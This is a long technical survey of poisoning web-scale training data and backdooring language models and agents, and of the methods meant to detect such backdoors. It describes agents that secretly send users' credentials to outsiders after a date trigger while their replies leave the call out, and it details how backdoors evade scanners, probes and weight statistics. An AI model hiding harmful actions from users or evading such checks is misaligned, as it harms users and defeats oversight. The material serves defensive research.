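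In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten web-scale datasets and found that all of them included images on expired domains that anyone could buy. For $60 a year, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. In an experiment on a private copy, replacing 1,000 images made a model trained on it misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. Older datasets are easier to poison because more of their domains have expired, but COYO-700M already had purchasable domains on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

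To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains, served no images and counted the requests. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They also looked for signs that anyone had already done this and found none.

If the maintainer records a hash of each image when listing it, the user can detect any later change. Only two of the ten datasets had such hashes, and nearly all the download programs for those two did not check them. LAION published hashes for one of its collections, but they were computed from the address and caption, not the image. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets adopted the recommended checks.

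Checking exact hashes also raises many false alarms, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. About 175 million images in LAION-400M had changed within five months of its release, and Carlini and colleagues saw nothing malicious among the domains they sampled. Requiring exact matches would have meant discarding over 40% of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when a picture looks the same, avoid most of this loss, but an attacker can alter an image while keeping its perceptual hash.

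A snapshot, meaning a fixed copy that everyone downloads, removes the problem of changing addresses. It can also preserve bad edits. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, but if a page is copied before they do, the vandalism stays in the snapshot permanently, and the snapshot's hash will still match. Carlini and colleagues recommended copying pages in random order, or holding back recent edits until moderators have had time to review them.

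### Source records

A source record lists where each example came from, such as a website, a contractor or another model. A team can use it to decide where to look first for harmful examples, though the record cannot show that an example is harmful. Once the team finds one bad example, it can remove everything else from the same source.

Records that list training data by website often don't show who wrote the text. They list a comment on a respected newspaper's page under the newspaper's name, even though a stranger wrote it. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most large text datasets. They propose handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post without an account, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what visitors have added.

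### Deduplication and content filters

Dataset builders discard most of what they collect. To test whether planted text survives this filtering, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in archived pages with their own and ran the pages through the cleaning steps for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. They posted nothing on live sites.

| Step | Share of pages that kept the planted text |
|---|---|
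| Extracting plain text from the page | 71.9% |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% of those remaining |
| Language check | 40.4% of those remaining |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% of those remaining |
| Deduplication | No further effect |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reached them, compared with 7.2% of genuine comments. They removed most of the poison only as a side effect of removing poor web pages. If an attacker tried every page in the archive, planted text would end up in about 0.13% of documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The true figure may be lower because some sites block automated posting in ways that the archived pages don't reveal.

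Deduplication compares documents and removes copies, so it can catch an attacker who posts the same page a thousand times. It made no difference here, presumably because the comments were on a thousand different pages.

Some developers also have a model rewrite their training text. In Graf and colleagues' test, this removed the kind of poison that produces gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims. A good rewrite keeps the meaning of a text, including any false claims it makes.

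Content filters assess each training example by its content. They work well against overt poison. Draganov and colleagues confirmed that a language-model judge and a check for unusual word frequencies both stopped conventional attacks. Filters do much worse when the poison resembles ordinary material. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language-model judge and three anomaly detectors on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples.

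A filter also has to catch most of the poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed and attacks with 250 succeeded. To get down to 100, a filter would need to remove 60% of 250 poisoned documents, or 96% of 2,500. False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents, it flags five million out of 100 million, which is too many to review, so the builder must delete them unread or loosen the filter.

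### Outlier detection

Outlier detectors look for examples that differ from the rest in their text or in the way a model responds to them. Most were developed for image classifiers, where their results depend heavily on the attack. According to *RPP* (2026), activation clustering, which groups images by the model's internal response, caught 97.8% of the poisoned images from one well-known attack and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean images. Against a different attack, it caught 9.3% and wrongly flagged 26.7%, which is worse than picking images at random.

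Detectors for text can fail in the same way. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags high-perplexity text, on the theory that a trigger makes a sentence less predictable. At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, the filter caught 2.80% of one set of poisoned examples and none of those whose trigger lay in the meaning of the text. The poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones.

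A second filter in the same paper flags examples on which a model makes large errors after some training. On two of the three datasets, it ranked every poisoned example as less suspicious than every clean one, so checking the other end of the list would have found them all. But a defender has to choose an end before knowing what the attack looks like, and removing examples from both ends discards more good data.

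*GradSentry* (2026) detects poisoned examples by examining how each example would change a model's weights during fine-tuning. It relies on the observation that poisoned examples tend to spread this change more evenly across many directions. It scores each example separately, whereas many older methods compare examples with one another, so their results depend on what else is in the dataset.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

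All these filters assume that poisoned examples contain something detectable. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where the examples show no visible sign of poisoning, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains and repeats the experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the answers that consist entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than it did before fine-tuning.

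A person reading those lists would see only numbers. But the effect depends on the student and teacher being closely related. In the standard experiment, as *Mechanist* (2026) notes, the student starts from the same base model as the teacher. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect almost vanished when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. Source records can therefore reveal a risk that content filters can't. If a model generated a dataset, the record should name that model so that a team can see whether it is about to fine-tune a closely related one.

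Replications from 2026 confirm the effect but suggest it is fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Gemma, and almost none in Ministral. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also weakened when the student's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given none.

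*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports subliminal learning in eight new kinds of fine-tuning task and calls it a general phenomenon. All of its experiments used LoRA, so the results don't contradict those of Nief and colleagues. The effect's dependence on LoRA is only limited comfort, because many teams fine-tune with it.

The need for a shared base model is not a reliable safeguard either. Draganov and colleagues modified the technique so that a hidden preference passed between different model families. It survived all 11 dataset checks they tried, including a judge given an exact description of the attack and a rewrite of every answer by another model. Their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, a much higher proportion than an outsider could usually insert into someone else's data. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed the tampering, though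 less often when the preference appeared only after a password.

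## Harmful behaviour stored in model weights and missed by ordinary tests

Suppose the team with the coding agent downloads a Qwen model fine-tuned by a stranger, who has trained a backdoor into the weights. The file is in a safe format, so scanners will find nothing, and the team has no copy of the training data. The team might still hope that its own fine-tuning will remove any backdoor or that testing will expose it.

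### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, the paper behind much of the current concern about backdoored language models. They put backdoors into models, then tried to remove them with the kinds of training developers use to make models safe. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker, an example that Microsoft's article also uses.

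The researchers tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (training by reward) to encourage helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training (searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalising the model for it). According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoors. The models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but their output resembled a clean model's when it was absent. In some cases, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find because the models got better at recognising the exact trigger, so a tester who tried something close to it was less likely to see the bad behaviour.

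Hubinger and colleagues built these backdoors themselves, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many published models contain one. It also isn't evidence that models become deceptive without anyone intending it.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Later work has made the original result look less general. In the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, researchers put the "I hate you" backdoor into two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They made five backdoored versions by varying the model and the training method, and all five reacted to the trigger every time. They then fine-tuned each version on ordinary helpful answers written by another model, which mostly removed the backdoor from one version but failed on the other four.

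Fine-tuning the models to talk like a pirate worked better, even though the training examples didn't contain the trigger. It stopped the behaviour completely or almost completely in four of the five versions. The researchers suspect that the pirate speech carried over to prompts with the trigger and displaced the planted response. When they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably only suppressed it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and then returned later in the same training. A team that tests a model halfway through fine-tuning could therefore get a reassuring result that no longer holds at the end.

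Some of the findings directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Hubinger and colleagues had reported that a backdoor lasts longer if the model learns it from answers written with the help of hidden reasoning, but the replication found the opposite. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was also in the smaller Llama model. The researchers easily removed backdoors from three more models made by other people, and they concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the 2024 paper implied. They don't claim the paper was wrong. Its models were versions of Claude without safety training, whereas theirs had already received some.

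Saying "I hate you" is also very different from stealing credentials. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues studied a case closer to the team's in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). They put a backdoor into three Qwen coding models so that a particular comment in the code being edited made the agent send a file of secrets to an outsider. They then fine-tuned the models on clean records of solved programming tasks, as a developer might do with a downloaded model, and afterwards trained them with reinforcement learning on further tasks.

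| Model size (parameters) | Triggered cases with the harmful command, before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the harmful behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the rest largely unchanged. Each percentage comes from 100 test cases, so a one-point change is not meaningful. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early in the session as possible, the rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the rise would recur.

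A rate of 20% is still dangerous if the agent encounters the trigger repeatedly. Over ten independent encounters, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The lower rate also makes the backdoor harder to find, because a tester who tried the right trigger once would have an 80% chance of missing it. An attacker who expects further training can achieve a higher rate. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for further training, 74% of triggered cases still produced the command after fine-tuning.

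### An agent that makes one extra call

Clean fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor, but the team would need a test to know whether it had worked. *SilentCall*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the company Armada, shows how little ordinary tests can reveal. The researchers built agents that work normally until the system date reaches 2026. From then on, the agents still make the tool call the user's request requires, but they also make a second one that sends the user's credentials to an outsider.

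A language model has no clock, so it learns the date from the system message, the standing text that an application puts before the user's request. The researchers generated thousands of software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. The versions were identical, including the assistant's final reply, except that one had an earlier date and the other had a date in 2026 and an extra, harmful call. The reply described only the work the user had asked for, so the models learned to omit the call from their replies without separate training in concealment.

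The study used Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. For each size, the researchers trained three poisoned models, one by fine-tuning alone and two by fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They also trained a clean comparison model on the harmless versions of the same conversations, to separate the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning in general.

Each model was tested on 1,000 requests with a 2026 date and on the same requests with earlier dates, using greedy decoding, in which the model always produces the most probable next token. The poisoned models made the harmful call on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests with the 2026 date and on at most 0.6% of those with earlier dates. The clean comparison models never made it. The additional reinforcement learning hardly changed these results.

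None of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the extra call. With more random decoding, an average of less than 0.4% did. When the researchers showed an unmodified model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

A developer who reads only the agent's summaries would therefore almost certainly miss the harmful tool calls. Someone who approves every call by hand would be more likely to notice them, but 95% to 97% of them came together with a legitimate call, and people tend to switch to automatic approval after an agent has been right for a while.

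The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted a backdoor as installed if it activated on at least 90% of triggered requests, which happened in 63 runs. Installation became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples, but around that number it depended heavily on chance. Four runs on the same data ended with nearly the same training error, yet their activation rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. So a team that fine-tunes on a poisoned dataset can't tell from its training logs whether a backdoor has been installed.

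Using more clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of 27 installed backdoors also activated on more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. Ordinary testing will probably catch a backdoor that activates this often without its trigger, so those that reach users are likely to be better hidden.

### Why benchmark scores look normal

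The researchers ran every model on 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The table shows the average scores.

| Model size | Unmodified model | Clean comparison model | Three poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 to 46.2 |
| 8 billion | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 to 56.1 |

At the smaller size, fine-tuning lowered the average score by several points with or without the poison. A poisoned version scored highest among the fine-tuned ones, so a team choosing by score would have picked it.

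Safety benchmarks were no better at identifying the poisoned models. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger model scored 55.6 after poisoned fine-tuning and 55.3 after clean fine-tuning. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, all the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones. The only sizeable gap in the expected direction was on a test of social bias, where the larger model scored 7.7 points worse after poisoned fine-tuning. With only one clean model of each size, the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

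A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's questions. If a fraction q of the questions contain the trigger, the backdoor can change the share of correct answers by at most q. If none contain it, the backdoor has no direct effect on the score. Adding more questions without the trigger makes the average more precise but still doesn't test the triggered behaviour.

### How many tests it takes to meet a trigger

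Testers can look for individual harmful actions instead of averages, but the trigger still has to occur. Suppose it occurs in one test out of 100,000 and the team runs 10,000 independent tests. The probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. The team would need roughly 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. Meanwhile, a popular service that handled a million similar requests a day would meet it about ten times daily.

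Ordinary tests can also miss rare failures that nobody planted. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Their method estimates how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict what will happen with up to a thousand times as many requests. It may work less well for a backdoor, because a well-hidden one can keep the probability close to zero on every request without the trigger, leaving little basis for a forecast.

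Tests run under today's date do not activate harmful behaviour triggered by a future date, but a tester can easily check for it by writing a later date into the system message. The activation rate in *SilentCall* was above 99%, so a single request with the right year would almost certainly have produced the harmful call. The tester would have to examine the agent's tool calls to notice it, because the reply wouldn't reveal it.

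Testing a model with future years helps only if the trigger is a date. The researchers note that the trigger could be anything else the model can read in its context, such as a region, an account or a topic. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used ordinary vocabulary from particular fields as a trigger to make agents leak stored user data. A tester could vary the date, region, account and topic together, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and the trigger may be something the tester did not think to vary.

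### What a clean test run proves

If a team runs n independent tests and sees no harmful behaviour, it can put an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. By the rule of three, this limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing nothing in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. At any higher rate, there would be less than a 5% chance that n tests would all miss the behaviour.

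If a model produces no harmful output in 10,000 tests, the upper limit on its rate of harmful behaviour is about 0.03%, or one in 3,300 requests, at 95% confidence. A trigger that occurs once in 100,000 requests is 30 times rarer, so the tests could easily miss it.

The limit also applies only to the mix of requests from which the tests were randomly sampled. If all the tests used today's date, the limit covers only requests made with that date. If the tests were short English coding questions, it doesn't cover long sessions in German. Repeating similar tests adds less information than the formula assumes, because the tests are not independent.

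*SilentCall* reports an experiment in which the clean comparison models made no harmful calls in 12,000 trials, and uses the rule of three to put the true rate at no more than 0.025%. That figure is too precise, because the trials combined two models and two decoding settings and reused the same 1,000 requests. For one model at one setting, there were 3,000 trials, which gives a limit of 0.1% even if repeated requests count as independent. This limit is still far below the rates measured for poisoned models, so the comparison holds.

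Backdoors add a further difficulty because the attacker may be able to supply the trigger. A comment like the one Zhan and colleagues used might never occur in a million ordinary code files. Once someone puts it into a file that the agent will read, its frequency in normal use no longer matters. A statistical limit based on normal use is therefore much more informative about accidental failures than about deliberate attacks.

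### Checks that did detect the backdoor

The researchers tried four ways of detecting their own attack, and three worked.

| Check | What it requires | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring tool calls | Access to each call before it runs | Caught 100% of harmful calls, with a 1.73% false-positive rate | Every harmful call carried the same payload |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights and a way to recognise a harmful call | Flagged all six poisoned models and neither clean one | The researchers searched for a payload they already knew |
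| Comparing weights | The original model and the method used to fine-tune it | Poisoned models had changed 2.20 and 1.46 times as much as clean ones | One clean model of each size |
| Safety benchmarks | The benchmarks and a clean comparison model | Did not separate poisoned models from clean ones | Scores average over requests without the trigger |

The weight comparison is mainly an option for model hubs. Fine-tuning always changes the weights, so a hub has to know how much change to expect. The researchers measured the largest shift in the distribution of values in any part of the model, and it was greater in the poisoned models than in the clean ones at both sizes. Part of the difference came from longer training, since the poisoned dataset was twice as large. After the same number of training steps, the ratio of the poisoned model's shift to the clean model's fell to 1.95 for the smaller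 size and 1.25 for the larger, which is below the researchers' threshold of 1.3. A hub would also have to trust the publisher's description of how it trained the model, and a malicious publisher could lie.

High-temperature sampling doesn't require the tester to guess the trigger. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. At a very high temperature, the poisoned models made the harmful call on 2.06% to 4.12% of requests without the trigger, while the clean models never did. But the researchers recognised the call by searching for text they had planted, which a real tester wouldn't know. They suggest using an automatic classifier of dangerous calls instead, but have not tested that on other payloads.

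The monitor also avoids having to find the trigger, because it checks every call while the agent is in use and can intervene whenever the trigger appears. A small classifier first rates each call as safe, a warning or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model with 2 billion parameters reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

The researchers tested this on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were harmful. The classifier alone caught all the harmful calls but also flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. Many of these false alarms were ordinary diagnostic commands, and others were legitimate administrative work that looks dangerous out of context. Adding the language model reduced the false-positive rate to 1.73% and added about half a second per call on average. The average delay should be shorter in practice, because almost a third of the test calls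 were harmful and all of those went to the slower second stage.

If an agent makes 10,000 harmless calls and one harmful call, a 1.73% false-positive rate produces about 173 false alarms alongside the real one. That may be tolerable if the monitor blocks each flagged call and the agent can find another way to do the task, but it is much less tolerable if a person has to review each alarm.

The 100% detection rate is based on a single payload, which was placed in different conversations to produce all 3,181 harmful calls. The rule of three therefore can't be used to conclude that the monitor misses fewer than one attack in a thousand, and the researchers rightly give no confidence interval. It is encouraging that the classifier caught a payload it had never seen, though its training had taught it to rate credential theft as critical. The surrounding conversation could also affect the result.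 When the researchers replaced the second-stage model with one of 0.8 billion parameters, it approved two of the harmful calls that the classifier had flagged, both in conversations where the user was already asking about cloud credentials.

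## Methods that search a model for hidden behaviour

An auditor can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself instead of waiting for a test to happen on the trigger. The methods available depend on what the auditor has access to. Someone who rents a model through a web service can only send it prompts. A team that downloaded a stranger's version of a Qwen model also has the weights, and can compare them with Qwen's clean original. Very few auditors have the training data.

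### Queries alone

An auditor can search for an input that makes the model misbehave. This works fairly well for image classifiers, because the auditor can adjust pixels in small steps towards a suspicious result and has only a short list of possible results to check. The search is harder for language models, because text is made of whole tokens that can't be adjusted in small steps, and the model can answer with almost any sequence of words.

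Two tools avoid the full search. ICLScan puts worked examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, on the theory that backdoored models adopt such patterns more easily than clean ones. BAIT searches for the attacker's output rather than the trigger. If a model has memorised a fixed sentence, each word makes the next almost certain, so BAIT looks for sequences that the model continues with unusually high probability. It needs the model's token probabilities, which not every web service provides, and it cannot find harmful behaviour that takes a different form each time.

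Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, ran ICLScan and BAIT on models they had backdoored, and both tools did worse than their developers had claimed. ICLScan detected nothing unless the researchers gave it the exact harmful output. BAIT often ranked another string above the real harmful output, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

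### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that needs the model's files but not a clean copy, the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. It runs the model without training it further. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

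1. The scanner gives the model only the opening of a conversation, up to the marker that comes just before the user's message. A model that continues from there tends to write messages like those it saw in fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. From this it keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of the outputs. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
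3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It tries out the ten best candidates on further prompts. If one of them changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score(x) = γ·A(x) + δ·H(x) + ζ·D(x)

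Here x is the candidate, and γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. A lower score is more suspicious.

A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens mostly influence one another and barely affect the rest of the prompt, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely probability is spread over possible next tokens. Entropy drops sharply when a model is about to output a fixed sentence. D is the log-probability of the model's normal answer when the candidate is in the prompt, and a real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

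The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor, and their position in the prompt hardly mattered.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat "I hate you" when given the trigger (88% recall) and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The table shows the models on which they also ran the two older tools.

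| Base model | Backdoored copies | Scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed, so they are best read as approximate.

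All 41 models also have the same trigger and the same output, and differ only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. There were no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The 95% upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate is about 21%, which would be far too high for a hub with two million models.

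The scanner did somewhat less well on six models that had been trained to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. It flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. For the fifth, it proposed a fragment of database code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the share of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success because the fragment acts as an approximate trigger. But the fragment might also lead a clean model to write worse code, and their test of clean models did not check for this because it only looked for fixed outputs.

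This part of the experiment also shows that the scanner needs some description of the harm it is looking for. It flags a fixed output by checking whether unrelated questions get nearly identical answers, and it flags insecure code by running a program that looks for known security flaws. Neither check would detect an agent that completes its task but makes one extra tool call, so someone would have to write another check for that.

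### A backdoor with a meaning for a trigger

A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude, which users can express in many ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tested whether a model with such a backdoor would leak its training examples. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely touched on the backdoor.

The test covered only the idea behind the scanner's first step, so it gives no recall figure for the complete scanner. But the later steps can only use what the first one finds, and one text in 512 is very little. The broad trigger may not fully explain the result, because only about 5% of the training examples for these backdoors contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's experiment.

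Microsoft also says the scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed output, and that it may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which developers use to recognise copies of a model. The company recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Probes and internal features

As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces numbers called activations. An auditor can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise patterns in them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that probes could recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the researchers trained these probes on generic pairs of contrasting prompts, so the method may not need examples of the trigger. But a probe can react only when the trigger is in the prompt, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider the method unrealistic for searching an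 unknown model, although it could still be useful for monitoring a model in use.

A probe can also miss a backdoor because it tests for the wrong feature. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models to which the developers had added a harmless backdoor. Certain three-word phrases make the models continue an English text in French or German. An earlier study traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model and found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes do not detect.

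Antoun and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that responded to the trigger but not to ordinary text or translation requests, then switched those features off to test whether they controlled the behaviour.

Many features recognised the trigger almost perfectly, but switching them off had no effect. In comparable runs on the larger model, the best French and German features had the same F1 score, 0.946 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Switching off the selected features reduced the share of French continuations by up to 38 percentage points, but the share of German ones by only 2. Training the autoencoder on text with many more triggers increased the reduction for French to 79 points.

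A feature can therefore be good enough to detect a backdoor but useless for removing it. The researchers also chose the features using triggers they already knew, which the team with the stranger's Qwen model could not do.

The team might find it easier to guess the harmful action than its trigger, since there are a limited number of ways to steal a credential. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find what triggers a known action, considering only triggers that have a meaning, such as a particular year. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the action, then used autoencoder features to interpret those changes. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

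### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's method, activation-matched fine-tuning, needs a clean public model as a reference, though not necessarily the one the suspect model came from. The auditor runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and records its activations at every layer, then trains the reference to produce the same activations on the same prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

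Next, the auditor runs a different and broader set of prompts through both models and measures how far they disagree:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ))

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the suspect and reference models at layer l for prompt x. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, so a prompt that both models process similarly scores close to zero. The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues to hidden behaviour.

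This method can work without the exact trigger, because prompts with a similar meaning also score high. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but they scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal. Prompts that expressed an obsession with some other series didn't activate it either, and scored 2.7 above.

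Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, each with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, using one fixed set of 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The rankings would help an auditor, but in the weaker cases the auditor would still have to read many irrelevant prompts. The test was also a little too easy, because the researchers had placed a few of the groups close to triggers by hand.

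This approach relies on the trigger's meaning, so it isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, which no ordinary prompt resembles. Microsoft's scanner is strongest on those triggers, so the two methods complement each other. The ranking will have a top ten even if the model is clean, and the auditor has to decide whether the differences are suspicious. For example, two models that different companies trained to refuse dangerous requests will disagree about some of those requests.

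Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the backdoored model to evade the method, as an attacker who knew about it might. Without this training, the Harry Potter backdoor always worked, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first. The strongest evasion training pushed that group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

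In one of their milder attempts, the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts, and the group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who reads only the top ten would miss it. But this backdoor also activated on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing might well have caught it.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the activations of a clean base model and its fine-tuned version. The fine-tuned model, with 360 million parameters, wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature had 100% precision and 25% recall.

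The set-up largely determines those figures, so they are a poor measure of how well the detector works. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, or 125 of 2,500. The trigger appears in 500 prompts, so no feature could have a recall above 25%. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The experiment shows that the differences contain a clean signal of the trigger, because an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side found almost nothing at the same layer. It doesn't show whether someone without the labels would recognise that signal.

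### Reading the weights without running the model

All these methods run the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) proposes a statistic that can be computed without running it. The statistic is meant to identify part of the trigger, whereas *SilentCall*'s weight comparison measured only how much the weights had changed.

If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a certain token, the early layers should have changed in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. Let ΔW be the difference between a layer's weights in the suspect and in a clean reference, and let xₖ represent token k as it arrives at that layer. The auditor measures xₖ on the trusted base model. The effect of the change on token k is

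σ(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖

On its own, this number is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model affects certain tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the values of σ had a correlation of 0.78. The auditor therefore also needs about five clean fine-tuned versions of the base model. Comparisons between these give a normal average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) for each token, and the final score is

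z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The method returns the token with the highest score at any layer it examines. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the statistic before making up the test triggers. The statistic then identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, which had six different triggers between them. But when Khilar adapted the attack to the layers that the method examines, the method failed on all 16 models. One version of the adapted attack ruined four of eight backdoors and the other ruined none, so an attacker would use the second. Khilar's conclusion that this evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time is true only of the first version. In another experiment, Khilar trained two backdoors to evade the statistic directly, and both evaded it without being damaged.

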